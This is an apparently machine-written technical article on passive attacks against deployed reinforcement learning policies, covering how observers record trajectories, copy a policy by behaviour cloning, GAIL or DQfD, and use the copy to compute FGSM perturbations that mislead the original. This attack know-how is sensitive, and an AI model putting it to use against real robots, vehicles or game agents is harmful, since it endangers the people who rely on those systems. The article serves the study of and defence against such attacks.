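# Passive test-time attacks on deployed reinforcement learning policies

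## The policy, its record and an observer who does not interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to video games, Go, robots, cars, share trading and the control of electricity grids. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Deployed policies often work in view of other people, and their observations and actions leave a record. In a passive test-time attack, an attacker uses that record to try to learn something the policy's owner would rather keep private. The attack is called "test-time" because the policy is already trained and in use, and "passive" because the attacker does not change how it runs.

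An attacker with a good enough record can train a copy of the policy, then sell the copy or use it to work out how to mislead the original. Other attackers want to know what the policy must avoid, how to beat it in a game, or what reward its designers trained it on. Observation may account for only part of what these attackers learn, because much of what a policy does follows from the task itself, and an attacker who knows the task can learn that much without seeing the policy.

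### A policy that balances a pole

In a standard small test problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. At each time step the agent pushes the cart left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of security in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks), describes tasks like this in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, R, P)$. $S$ is the set of states, which for the cart means every combination of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. $A$ is the set of actions, here the two pushes. $R$ is the reward. $P$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, which for the cart is determined by physics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends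 only on the current state and action.

A deterministic policy $\pi$ maps each state to one action. A stochastic policy gives every action a probability and draws one, so it may push left on Monday and right on Tuesday from exactly the same state. The agent's aim in either case is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

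Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 100 if the pole never falls and about 9.6 if it falls after ten more rewards.

Two functions describe a policy's expected return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and then follows $\pi$. When the pole leans slightly to the right, pushing right moves the cart back underneath it, but a competent policy could also recover from one push to the left, so the two actions have nearly equal values. When the pole is about to fall, their values differ greatly because only one of the pushes saves it.

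Two training algorithms appear often in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate $Q$ from stored experience, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected.

Any such agent leaves a trajectory, the time-ordered list of its observations and actions, with rewards where they are visible. The trajectory normally doesn't include $Q$, $V$ or the action probabilities, so somebody who sees the cart pushed to the right learns which action the policy took but not whether the choice was close. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why copying a policy is harder than copying an image classifier. Methods for stealing classifiers often use the confidence scores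 returned with each answer, whereas a deployed agent typically exposes only its action.

### What an outsider sees is usually not what the policy sees

Everything that matters about the cart is visible, but this isn't true of most agents, so it helps to distinguish the true state of the environment, the observation the policy receives, and what an outsider can record. Behzadan and Munir write the observation as the state plus sensor noise, $o_t = s_t + \alpha_{s_t}$. Wu and colleagues use the more general partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each given the new state and the action that led to it. Neither formulation includes the outsider's view, which is separate from the policy's and often worse.

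Sometimes an observer can recover almost all of the policy's input. A single camera frame of the cart shows position and angle but not velocities, which the observer can estimate from two successive frames. The DQN that learned Atari games took four consecutive screen images as input, so a clean screen recording contains nearly everything the policy received.

A driverless car is a much harder case. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) divides such a car into perception, planning and control. Perception combines cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging, with a reach of up to 200 metres) and may give the planner a summary of detected objects instead of the raw signals. The planner's action may be "change lane", for example, which the control layer turns into a sequence of steering commands. A person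 filming from the pavement therefore records neither the planner's input nor its decision, only the street from another angle and the car's movement. Newer "end-to-end" systems go straight from raw sensor data to driving commands, which removes the hidden intermediate stages, but the person on the pavement still doesn't have the car's sensor data.

The best-known use of a record is to train a copy of the policy. This requires at least matched pairs of observation and action, as *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. An observer who sees only the scene must first reconstruct those pairs, and any errors in the reconstruction carry over to the copy.

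Rewards are often missing too. An outsider can count the seconds that a pole stays up, but can't see the extra terms that designers commonly add to the training reward to speed up learning. The attacker in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) uses a crude substitute that is 1 if the agent succeeds at its task and 0 otherwise.

### Where records come from

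Public behaviour is the most obvious source. Demontis and colleagues name Waymo and Tesla as companies that use reinforcement learning in their cars, and an observer can record those cars on public roads. Such a record is easy to make, but it has all the viewpoint problems just described.

Game logs are far cleaner. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, anyone could follow the moves, and spectators of Go can see everything on the board. But the moves came from the complete system, which combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, so a copy of the networks alone would not play the same way. Observers also see no reward until the game ends.

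Radio and network traffic can carry the agent's signals themselves. Demontis and colleagues describe cooperative driving, in which vehicles send one another their position, velocity and intentions, and they also note the links inside a vehicle, from sensor to controller and from controller to actuator. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of threat models on an adversary who taps signals of this sort. The adversary cannot interact with the victim's environment and can only eavesdrop on the actions and rewards that pass between agent and environment. (A threat model is a statement of what an attacker is supposed to know and be able to do. Theirs posits an eavesdropper; it is not a report of one.)

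An observer can also use data that the owners release. D4RL, a public collection of trajectories from simulated tasks that researchers use to train agents without live interaction, includes runs of trained policies. Such data is the best an observer can get because it records the observations as the policy received them. An operator's private logs are equally good if an observer can obtain them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists observations, the action channel, logs and model queries as separate points of access in its checklist for describing an attacker, and an attacker who has one doesn't necessarily have the others.

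### Passive and active, black box and white box

Behzadan and Munir sort attacks by the three classic properties of computer security. Integrity means that the agent learns and acts as its designer intended, and availability means that it can do so when needed. Confidentiality covers the agent's internal configuration, which they take to include the reward function, the training mechanism (the algorithm and its settings) and the learned policy.

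Behzadan and Munir distinguish passive attacks from active attacks, which manipulate what the policy does. A passive attack leaves the target's normal functioning undisturbed and infers facts about its model from "state-inference pairs", the inputs the policy receives and the decisions it makes. They classify passive test-time attacks as attacks on confidentiality because these extract information about the agent. Such attacks can also cause the loss of a proprietary asset, they add, and an adversary who knows the internals can launch further attacks with more precision.

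Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with small changes to the input. The attacker can then fairly routinely find a perturbation, a small bounded change to an observation that makes the policy choose a different action. Demontis and colleagues consider full knowledge unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. It remains a normal assumption, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it, calling it "widely adopted" and defending it as a tool for auditing.

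A black-box attacker lacks the policy's parameters, but the term covers both attackers who query the policy and attackers who only observe it. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box adversary can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. The imitation attack in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) needs no knowledge of the network's architecture or parameters, but it does need to choose inputs and see the network's outputs. Demontis and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who relies on external observation, such as monitoring the agent's actions, and only this usage fits an observer who does not interfere.

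In the cart example, an attacker with queries can query the policy to find out what it does when the pole leans ten degrees and the cart is near the end of its track. An observer has to wait for that to happen, and the wait is longer when the policy is better. The observer is therefore limited by coverage, the share of situations that appear in the recorded trajectories. So a "black-box" result that depended on queries doesn't automatically apply to an observer.

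Behzadan and Munir also distinguish information about the agent from information about the environment, and an attacker can know a lot about one and nothing about the other. In their example, the video game Pong, an adversary who knows the game's dynamics and sees the target's actions perfectly can predict what comes next and plan a sequence of disturbances. If the adversary's view of those actions is noisy or intermittent, such planning may become infeasible, even if the adversary knows the game well.

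Observing the victim is also useful only if it improves on what an attacker can do with knowledge of the environment alone. In a 2017 experiment described in their survey, Behzadan and Munir trained a second DQN in the victim's environment, with the victim's known reward function, and computed perturbations on it. More than 70% of these also worked on the victim, an effect known as transfer. The attacker recorded none of the victim's behaviour, but had the environment and the reward function, and happened to use the same type of algorithm. Later experiments by other researchers, also in the survey, found that transfer weakened when the attacker did not know the algorithm and its settings. A recording should therefore help most when the attacker lacks the environment, the reward function or the algorithm, and rather little when the attacker can reproduce the whole task.

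### Recording, modelling, use

An attack that begins with watching has three stages. First, the attacker records trajectories. Second, the attacker does the modelling offline, without involving the victim. This usually produces a surrogate policy, a model trained to act as the victim does, whose gradients the attacker can compute. Third, the attacker uses whatever the modelling produced.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack whose preparation is entirely passive. The attacker learns a model of what counts as a violation from prerecorded demonstrations of nominally safe behaviour, then uses a surrogate policy to search for perturbations. Neither step queries the victim. The attack stops being passive when the attacker applies the perturbations to the victim's observations.

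Many attacks that start with a recording end with the delivery of a perturbation, which requires its own kind of access. For example, someone who can film a robot cannot necessarily write to its camera feed. Showing that recorded behaviour is enough to compute a harmful perturbation therefore does not establish that the same attacker could deliver it.

Other uses of a copied policy do not involve the victim again. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) treats policy extraction as a case of imitation learning, an established technique for training an agent from examples of another's behaviour, and the copy itself is the goal. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) lists competitive misuse, unauthorized redistribution and adversarial transfer as uses of a stolen model. The list is about models behind query interfaces, but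 it applies equally well to a copy made from recordings. Only adversarial transfer involves returning to the original policy.

### How surveys file these attacks

Recent surveys list very few passive attacks on reinforcement learning, partly because of how they classify attacks. Demontis and colleagues mark each attack by whether the attacker changes some signal, $c(x)$, or monitors it, $m(x)$. Of the 50 attacks in their overview, only *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* has the monitoring mark, and copying a model is the only test-time breach of privacy they record. They call the literature on the privacy of these models scarce. Yet the same table lists the snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, whose adversary gathers information purely by eavesdropping, as an attack that changes observations. That classification is correct for the attack's last stage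 but omits the eavesdropping in its first.

Wu and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the system they target: state, action, reward or model. They put policy extraction under "model space", which they define as interference with a model's structure, parameters or weights, although extracting a policy changes none of these. They discuss three extraction attacks, while Demontis and colleagues count only one. Two of the three query the victim. The third, the same 2020 attack, is the only one that Wu and colleagues describe as working from observed behaviour alone.

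## Training a copy of the policy from recorded trajectories

A good recording gives the attacker a long list of observations, each paired with the action the victim took. The attacker can use these pairs as supervised training data for a neural network that predicts the action from the observation, and then use that network as a policy. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest method in imitation learning. Most research on imitation learning assumes a willing teacher, called "the expert", such as a person who shows a robot how to grasp a cup. An attacker can apply the same methods without the consent of the victim's owner, but gets no help from a teacher.

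### Behaviour cloning

Suppose the recording contains $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each, and write $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ for the observation and action at step $t$ of episode $i$. Behaviour cloning commonly picks the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies that the attacker's network can represent. A copy that gives the victim's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss at that step, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, many people instead use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

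Behaviour cloning needs no rewards or simulator, so an attacker who has only recorded trajectories can use it. Such an attacker can't run the copy to measure its performance and has to judge it by its loss on recordings held back from training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) tested how well this loss predicts reward on a simulated two-legged walker. The held-back logarithmic loss tracked the copy's reward closely. Squared error tracked it less closely, and some copies with roughly the same loss earned quite different rewards.

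### The cost of not being able to ask

A copy can predict the victim's actions almost perfectly on the recording and still do badly when it controls the system itself. In the cart-pole task, for example, a good policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recording contains few steep leans. If the copy pushes the wrong way once, the pole may lean further than it ever does in the recording. The copy had no such states in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the states it was trained on.

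*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the gap between the victim's expected return and the copy's can grow with the square of the episode's length, $T$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the victim, averaged over the states that the victim visits. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the copy's expected return can be up to $\varepsilon T^2$ lower than the victim's. With $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 250, or half of the largest possible return.

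A loss this large is possible even for a copy that is right 99.9% of the time. Over a 500-step episode, such a copy disagrees with the victim 0.5 times on average. If every disagreement comes at the first step, and a wrong first step forfeits all the reward, half of the episodes earn nothing and the expected loss is exactly 250. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly and independently across the 500 steps, and any mistake still forfeits the remaining reward, the expected loss is about 107.

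The standard remedy is to query the victim for its actions in the states that the copy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that first trains a copy on the trajectories of an expert, here the victim. It then runs the copy, labels every state the copy reached with the expert's action, adds these labeled states to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the copy's mistakes lead to.

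For DAgger, the shortfall is at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, or the largest gap in action value between the expert's choice and any alternative. If $u = 1$, then with the same numbers $uT\varepsilon$ is $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$, compared with 250 for plain cloning.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. The constant may well be larger than 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is now measured on states that the successive copies visited, where the expert may be harder to predict. The guarantee also takes on the order of $uT$ rounds of questions. $u$ is small only if the expert can recover from mistakes. A wrong push does almost no harm when the pole is upright, but in a task where any wrong action is fatal, $u$ is close to $T$ and the advantage disappears.

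A passive observer can't use DAgger, because every request for a label is a query to the victim. Even with a perfect simulator, the observer can see the copy go wrong but can't see what the victim would have done in the same states.

### What newer theory changes

The $T^2$ bound made plain cloning look hopeless for long tasks, yet people kept using it with success. Foster and colleagues explain much of the gap. They assume that the victim is deterministic, that $\Pi$ contains the victim's policy, and that the copy uses one network for all time steps, as nearly all practical ones do. Then cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

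$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is expected return, $\pi^\star$ is the victim, $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the episode enters only through $R$. With rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, $R = T$, so the guaranteed loss grows linearly with $T$, and twice as many recorded episodes halve it.

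The proof counts whole episodes, whereas the older one counted steps. If a deterministic copy starts in the same state as the victim, the two follow the same trajectory until they first disagree. The share of episodes with at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the victim or the copy is acting. The copy loses no reward in an episode without a disagreement, and at most $R$ in any other. Foster and colleagues show that the share of episodes with a disagreement shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, with no extra factor of $T$.

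Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, because it concerns a different question. A per-step error of 0.001 over 500 steps could mean that the copy differs from the policy in half of all episodes, or in only one in a thousand. An attacker who has measured only the per-step error therefore can't rule out a loss of 250. Counting the held-out episodes that the copy predicts without a mistake would be more informative.

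Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method that queries the expert improves on cloning for every set of policies. An observer's inability to query may therefore matter much less than the figures 250 and 0.5 suggest, but in some problems it still matters a lot. In one of their examples, a state that the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is following. A learner who steers into that state finds out almost immediately, whereas an observer has to learn from ordinary recordings, and after $n$ of them the expected loss can still be on the order of $T/n$. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it clearly shows how poor coverage can hurt an observer.

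They also tested the theory on policies of the kind an attacker might copy. They cloned two PPO agents, one controlling the walker and one playing the Atari game Beamrider from screen images, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The copies' shortfall in return (scaled so that the original always earned 1) did not grow with episode length, and for Beamrider it shrank. But each copy had the same network architecture as its original, though it started from random weights, and the researchers made the originals play deterministically.

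An observer can't count on either condition. If $\Pi$ does not contain the victim's policy, the extra factor of $T$ can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. This problem is severe for someone who films a car from the pavement, since there may be no function of the video that reproduces decisions the car based on its lidar. If the victim is stochastic, the guaranteed bound on the loss falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case an attacker needs on the order of $T^2$ episodes to learn anything useful.

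### Robots and other continuous systems

The theory is less encouraging for continuous actions, such as a robot's torques or a car's steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a smooth, deterministic expert acting in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. It proves that even in some of these systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy in operation exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, whatever its loss function.

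The proof relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics, the rule by which actions change the state. The learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and can't tell from the recordings which one is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Any copy that does imitate the expert on the recorded states destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then compound.

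Some of the ways to avoid this result are available to an observer, such as training a more complicated kind of copy. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample. With action chunking, the copy commits to several actions at once without taking a new observation in between. On the difficult system from the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. An attacker who knows the dynamics can also avoid the result in principle.

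Plain cloning also works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the possible states, but that depends on the victim. A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), presents exploratory data collection as a complement to chunking, but this remedy requires control over the demonstrations, and an observer can't tell the victim to explore. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, exponential growth of errors is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns from recordings alone.

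These results describe worst cases. The walker that Foster and colleagues cloned also has continuous actions, but copies of its policy kept working over 500 steps. I expect real robots to fall between the worst cases and the walker, so an attacker can't know in advance how many recordings are enough.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

An attacker who has a replica environment can let the copy practise. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, describe a method, DQfD, that first trains on recordings and then continues by ordinary reinforcement learning. It learns an estimate of the action value $Q$ by minimising a sum of four terms:

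$$L = L_1 + w_1 L_{10} + w_2 L_E + w_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The factors $w$ set the relative importance of the terms.

$L_1$ is the double Q-learning variant of the usual deep Q-network loss. It is the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The current network selects that action and an older copy estimates its value, which reduces overestimation. This term makes the values of successive states consistent.

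$L_{10}$ does the same over ten steps, adding ten recorded rewards before using an estimate. This carries information about later rewards back to earlier states faster, which matters when the recording is short.

$L_E$ is the part that imitates:

$$L_E = \max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + m(a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the recorded action, and the margin $m$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim pushed right, and the network values right at 5.0 and left at 4.5. The maximum is then $4.5 + 0.8 = 5.3$, and the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero only when the recorded action's value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8. Without this term, the network could assign unrealistically high values to actions the victim never took, since there are no data to correct them, and $L_1$ would spread those values to other states. Because the margin is added for training, an attacker can't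 treat the resulting values as the victim's own.

$L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises large network weights, to stop the network from memorising a small recording.

DQfD requires recorded rewards as well as actions, and it needs an environment to practise in. During practice, $L_E$ applies only to the recorded steps. On other steps the copy learns only from reward, so it may become a better player than the original but a less accurate copy of it. Hester and colleagues trained DQfD on three to twelve games by a human player in each of 42 Atari titles. It outscored the best recorded game in 14 titles, whereas pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in all 42. Humans are hard to imitate, partly because they may use information that the network doesn't receive. Imitating a victim policy should be easier if the network receives the same screen input as the victim.

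Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, turned DQfD into an attack. Their adversary passively records a cart-and-pole agent, observes its rewards exactly and has a replica of its environment. Behzadan and Hsu copied DQN, PPO and A2C agents from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 recorded steps. The largest recording is equivalent to ten full episodes. They then trained the copies in the replica for 100,000 steps, which was too few to reach an optimal policy but enough to make the copies useful for computing attacks on the originals.

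Each copy therefore trained mostly in the replica, with at least 20 steps there for every recorded step. Behzadan and Hsu did not train a comparison policy in the replica without recordings, so their experiment doesn't show how much the recordings added to what the attacker would have gained from training in the replica alone.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the copy practise without knowing the reward. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other. One is the copy. The other is a discriminator, $D$, which receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the copy and not from the expert. Training looks for a balance point of

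$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log(1 - D)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{copy}}\big[\log D\big] - \beta H$$

The first average is over the expert's recorded steps and the second is over the copy's own. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this expression and the copy to decrease it. $H$ measures the randomness of the copy's actions, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training encourages that randomness. Ho and Ermon set $\beta$ to zero in nearly all their tests.

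In each round, the copy runs in the environment to produce new trajectories, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The copy then takes a reinforcement learning step to reduce $\log D$, which is low where the discriminator classifies the copy's behavior as the expert's. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the copy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert does.

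Adversarial imitation learning deals with compounding errors in a way that cloning can't. A copy that drifts into unfamiliar states is penalised because the discriminator can distinguish them from the recorded states, so the copy learns to return to familiar ones. But the recording doesn't show how the victim would have recovered, so the copy may do it quite differently.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using recorded trajectories of about 50 steps. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm task, where it needed fewer recordings. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from rewards had.

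All these methods use recorded pairs of observation and action. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | Rewards | Environment to practise in | Answers from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | No |
| DAgger | No | Yes | Yes |
| DQfD | Yes | Yes | No |
| GAIL | No | Yes | No |

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) describes a variant of GAIL that doesn't need the actions either. Its discriminator compares transitions from one state to the next, so the method suits an observer who has only video.

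### Naming the algorithm, then copying the policy

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* describes a two-step attack. The attacker first works out which reinforcement learning algorithm trained the victim, then uses GAIL to train the copy. GAIL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to update the copy, and Chen and colleagues found that the copy is much better when this is the algorithm that trained the victim.

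To do this, they trained their own policies, known as shadow models, in the victim's environment. For both the cart and the Atari game Pong, they used five algorithm families (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR) and kept 50 good policies from each, or 250 per environment. They took 50 sequences of up to 200 actions from every policy, then trained a recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, to predict the algorithm family from the actions alone.

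In the cart task, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised PPO in 99% of cases and DQN in 95%, but ACER in only 54%. Accuracy was higher in Pong, which has six actions instead of two.

These numbers look better than they should because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets. Sequences from the same policy could land in both, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual policies. This worry is eased by a second experiment, in which they trained new victims with different learning rates or longer training and average accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. Accuracy fell to 71.6% when the victim had an extra network layer. The classifier evidently picks up something general about the algorithms, but it can't identify a family outside its list.

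For the second half, they ran GAIL on the cart task, using PPO or DQN to update the copy. Copies often reached the victim's reward when trained with the victim's algorithm, but rarely otherwise. Results varied from run to run, so the attacker repeats the process until a copy gets as much reward as the victim, which requires measuring the reward of both. In the PPO example they show, the first attempt failed and the second succeeded.

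To measure how similarly the two policies act, they also fed both the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For PPO, it was below 0.05 on 97% of the states. That is close, but a divergence below 0.05 still allows differences as large as the victim pushing left half the time and the copy pushing left two-thirds of the time.

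The most useful comparison was with another policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm, without imitation. Its actions differed from the victim's much more than the copy's did, so the copy learned something specific to the victim from the recordings, beyond what training on the same task with the same algorithm produces.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker operate the victim and start it in different situations, which a passive observer can't do. But the copying uses only trajectories from normal operation, so an observer with equally good recordings and a replica environment could carry it out.

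### A theorem about fixed states

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that a good enough imitation method yields a copy with nearly the victim's return, but I don't think the theorem shows this.

The proof compares the rewards that the victim's actions and the copy's actions would earn in the same sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The two sums differ only at steps where the actions differ, so a few wrong actions can change the total only a little. But when the copy runs on its own, a wrong action changes the next state and every state after it, so the argument does not cover this case.

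In the cart task, each step gives a reward of at most 1, so one wrong push on a fixed sequence can lower the total by at most 1. In a real run, a wrong push at step 10 can make the pole fall and lose the reward from the remaining 490 steps. The theorem doesn't account for this effect, which produces the $T^2$ in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

No recording can establish that the theorem's premise holds for states missing from the recording. The premise requires the copy to act like the victim on *every* sequence of states, including those that the copy's own mistakes lead to. If the premise held, the $uT\varepsilon$ bound from Ross and colleagues would apply. The experiments don't have this problem, since Chen and colleagues ran their copies and measured the reward they earned.

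### Return and fidelity

A copy can succeed by earning a high return, which means it does the task well, or by having high fidelity, which means it acts as the victim does, mistakes included. A copy that matches the victim in every state earns the same return, but the bound shows that a copy with 99.9% agreement can still lose half of that return. Equal return is only weak evidence of fidelity, because good policies can differ wherever the choice of action matters little. While the pole is near upright, for example, pushing left and pushing right have almost the same value, so two excellent policies can constantly choose different pushes.

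What an attacker needs from the copy depends on how they plan to use it. Someone who wants to use or sell it as a product needs it to earn high return. An attacker who already has a replica of the environment and the reward function may be able to get that return through ordinary training, without recording any trajectories.

An attacker who wants to compute perturbations needs a copy that responds to small input changes as the victim does. The copy's return matters less, as Behzadan and Hsu's half-trained copies illustrate. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations transferred more often when the copy used the same algorithm as the victim.

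An attacker who will play against the victim in a game needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the victim in the positions the attacker plans to create. Normal play may never have reached those positions, so limited coverage in the recordings is likely to be the main obstacle. An attacker who wants to infer the victim's reward or training data also needs a copy that keeps the victim's peculiarities. DQfD is a poor choice for either purpose because it also trains the copy to earn reward, which tends to remove those mistakes and peculiarities.

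A copy that matches the policy on the recorded states may not match it on other states. Chen and colleagues copied policies that carried a watermark, a set of unusual responses to states outside normal operation. The copies earned the same return as the originals in the ordinary task but did not reproduce the watermark.

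## Using the copy to compute disturbances that mislead the original

An attacker who has trained a copy can use white-box methods to find a perturbation that changes the copy's action, then add the same perturbation to the original's observations. Whether the original also changes its action depends on how similarly the two policies respond to small changes in their input. Two policies can respond differently to such changes even if they take the same actions in normal operation.

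### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input up or down by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the policy's preferred action less likely. It is easiest to follow for a linear policy. Suppose a victim has three inputs and computes the score

$$g(x) = x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3$$

The policy pushes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. The current score is 0.3, so it pushes right. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$, which changes the score by $-(1 + 2 + 0.5)\,\varepsilon = -3.5\,\varepsilon$. The action flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.3/3.5$, or about 0.086. No other perturbation that changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$ reduces the score more.

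A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it is often close to linear, and its gradient takes the place of the weights. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to trained policies. If $a^\star$ is the action the policy prefers, the perturbation is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big), \qquad J(x) = -\log \pi(a^\star \mid x)$$

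The attack makes the policy's preferred action less likely, which does harm on the assumption that the policy is good at its task. Attacking a DQN this way takes an extra step because a DQN always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change in the input usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues converted the DQN's action values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, and used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation.

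Policies that work from images are especially vulnerable because they have so many inputs. The Atari policies in this experiment took four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If every pixel had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in a linear score, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 would move the score by about 0.28. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only 0.002, since most of the effects would cancel out. In many of the tests by Huang and colleagues, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Rounding the image to 8-bit values erases a change this small, so an attacker would have to make it after the rounding.

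### What changes when the gradient comes from a copy

An attacker who has only a copy of the linear policy has to use the copy's weights. Suppose the copy's score is

$$\hat g(x) = 0.8x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.1x_3$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, so the slight errors in 0.8 and −1.5 don't matter. But the third weight has the wrong sign, so the attacker raises $x_3$ instead of lowering it. The victim's score changes by $-(1 + 2 - 0.5)\,\varepsilon = -2.5\,\varepsilon$, and the action flips only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.12, which is 40% larger than the step needed with the victim's own gradient.

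More generally, let $p$ be the share of the victim's absolute weight that lies on inputs whose sign the copy has right. The required step grows by a factor of $1/(2p-1)$. Here $p$ is 3/3.5, so the factor is 1.4. At $p = 0.6$ the step must be five times as large, and at $p = 0.5$ the perturbation has no effect on the score. With 28,224 equally weighted pixels, though, a perturbation with $p = 0.6$ still moves the score over 30 times as far as random noise typically would. A poor copy can therefore be useful against a policy that takes images as input.

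The copy can have such sign errors even if it predicts every recorded action correctly. Suppose $x_3$ was one fifth of $x_2$ in every recorded step. The victim's score is then $x_1 - 1.9x_2$, and the copy's is $0.8(x_1 - 1.9x_2)$. These scores always have the same sign, so the copy's predictions are all correct, and more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the wrong weight. But the perturbation breaks the relationship between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the two policies then respond differently.

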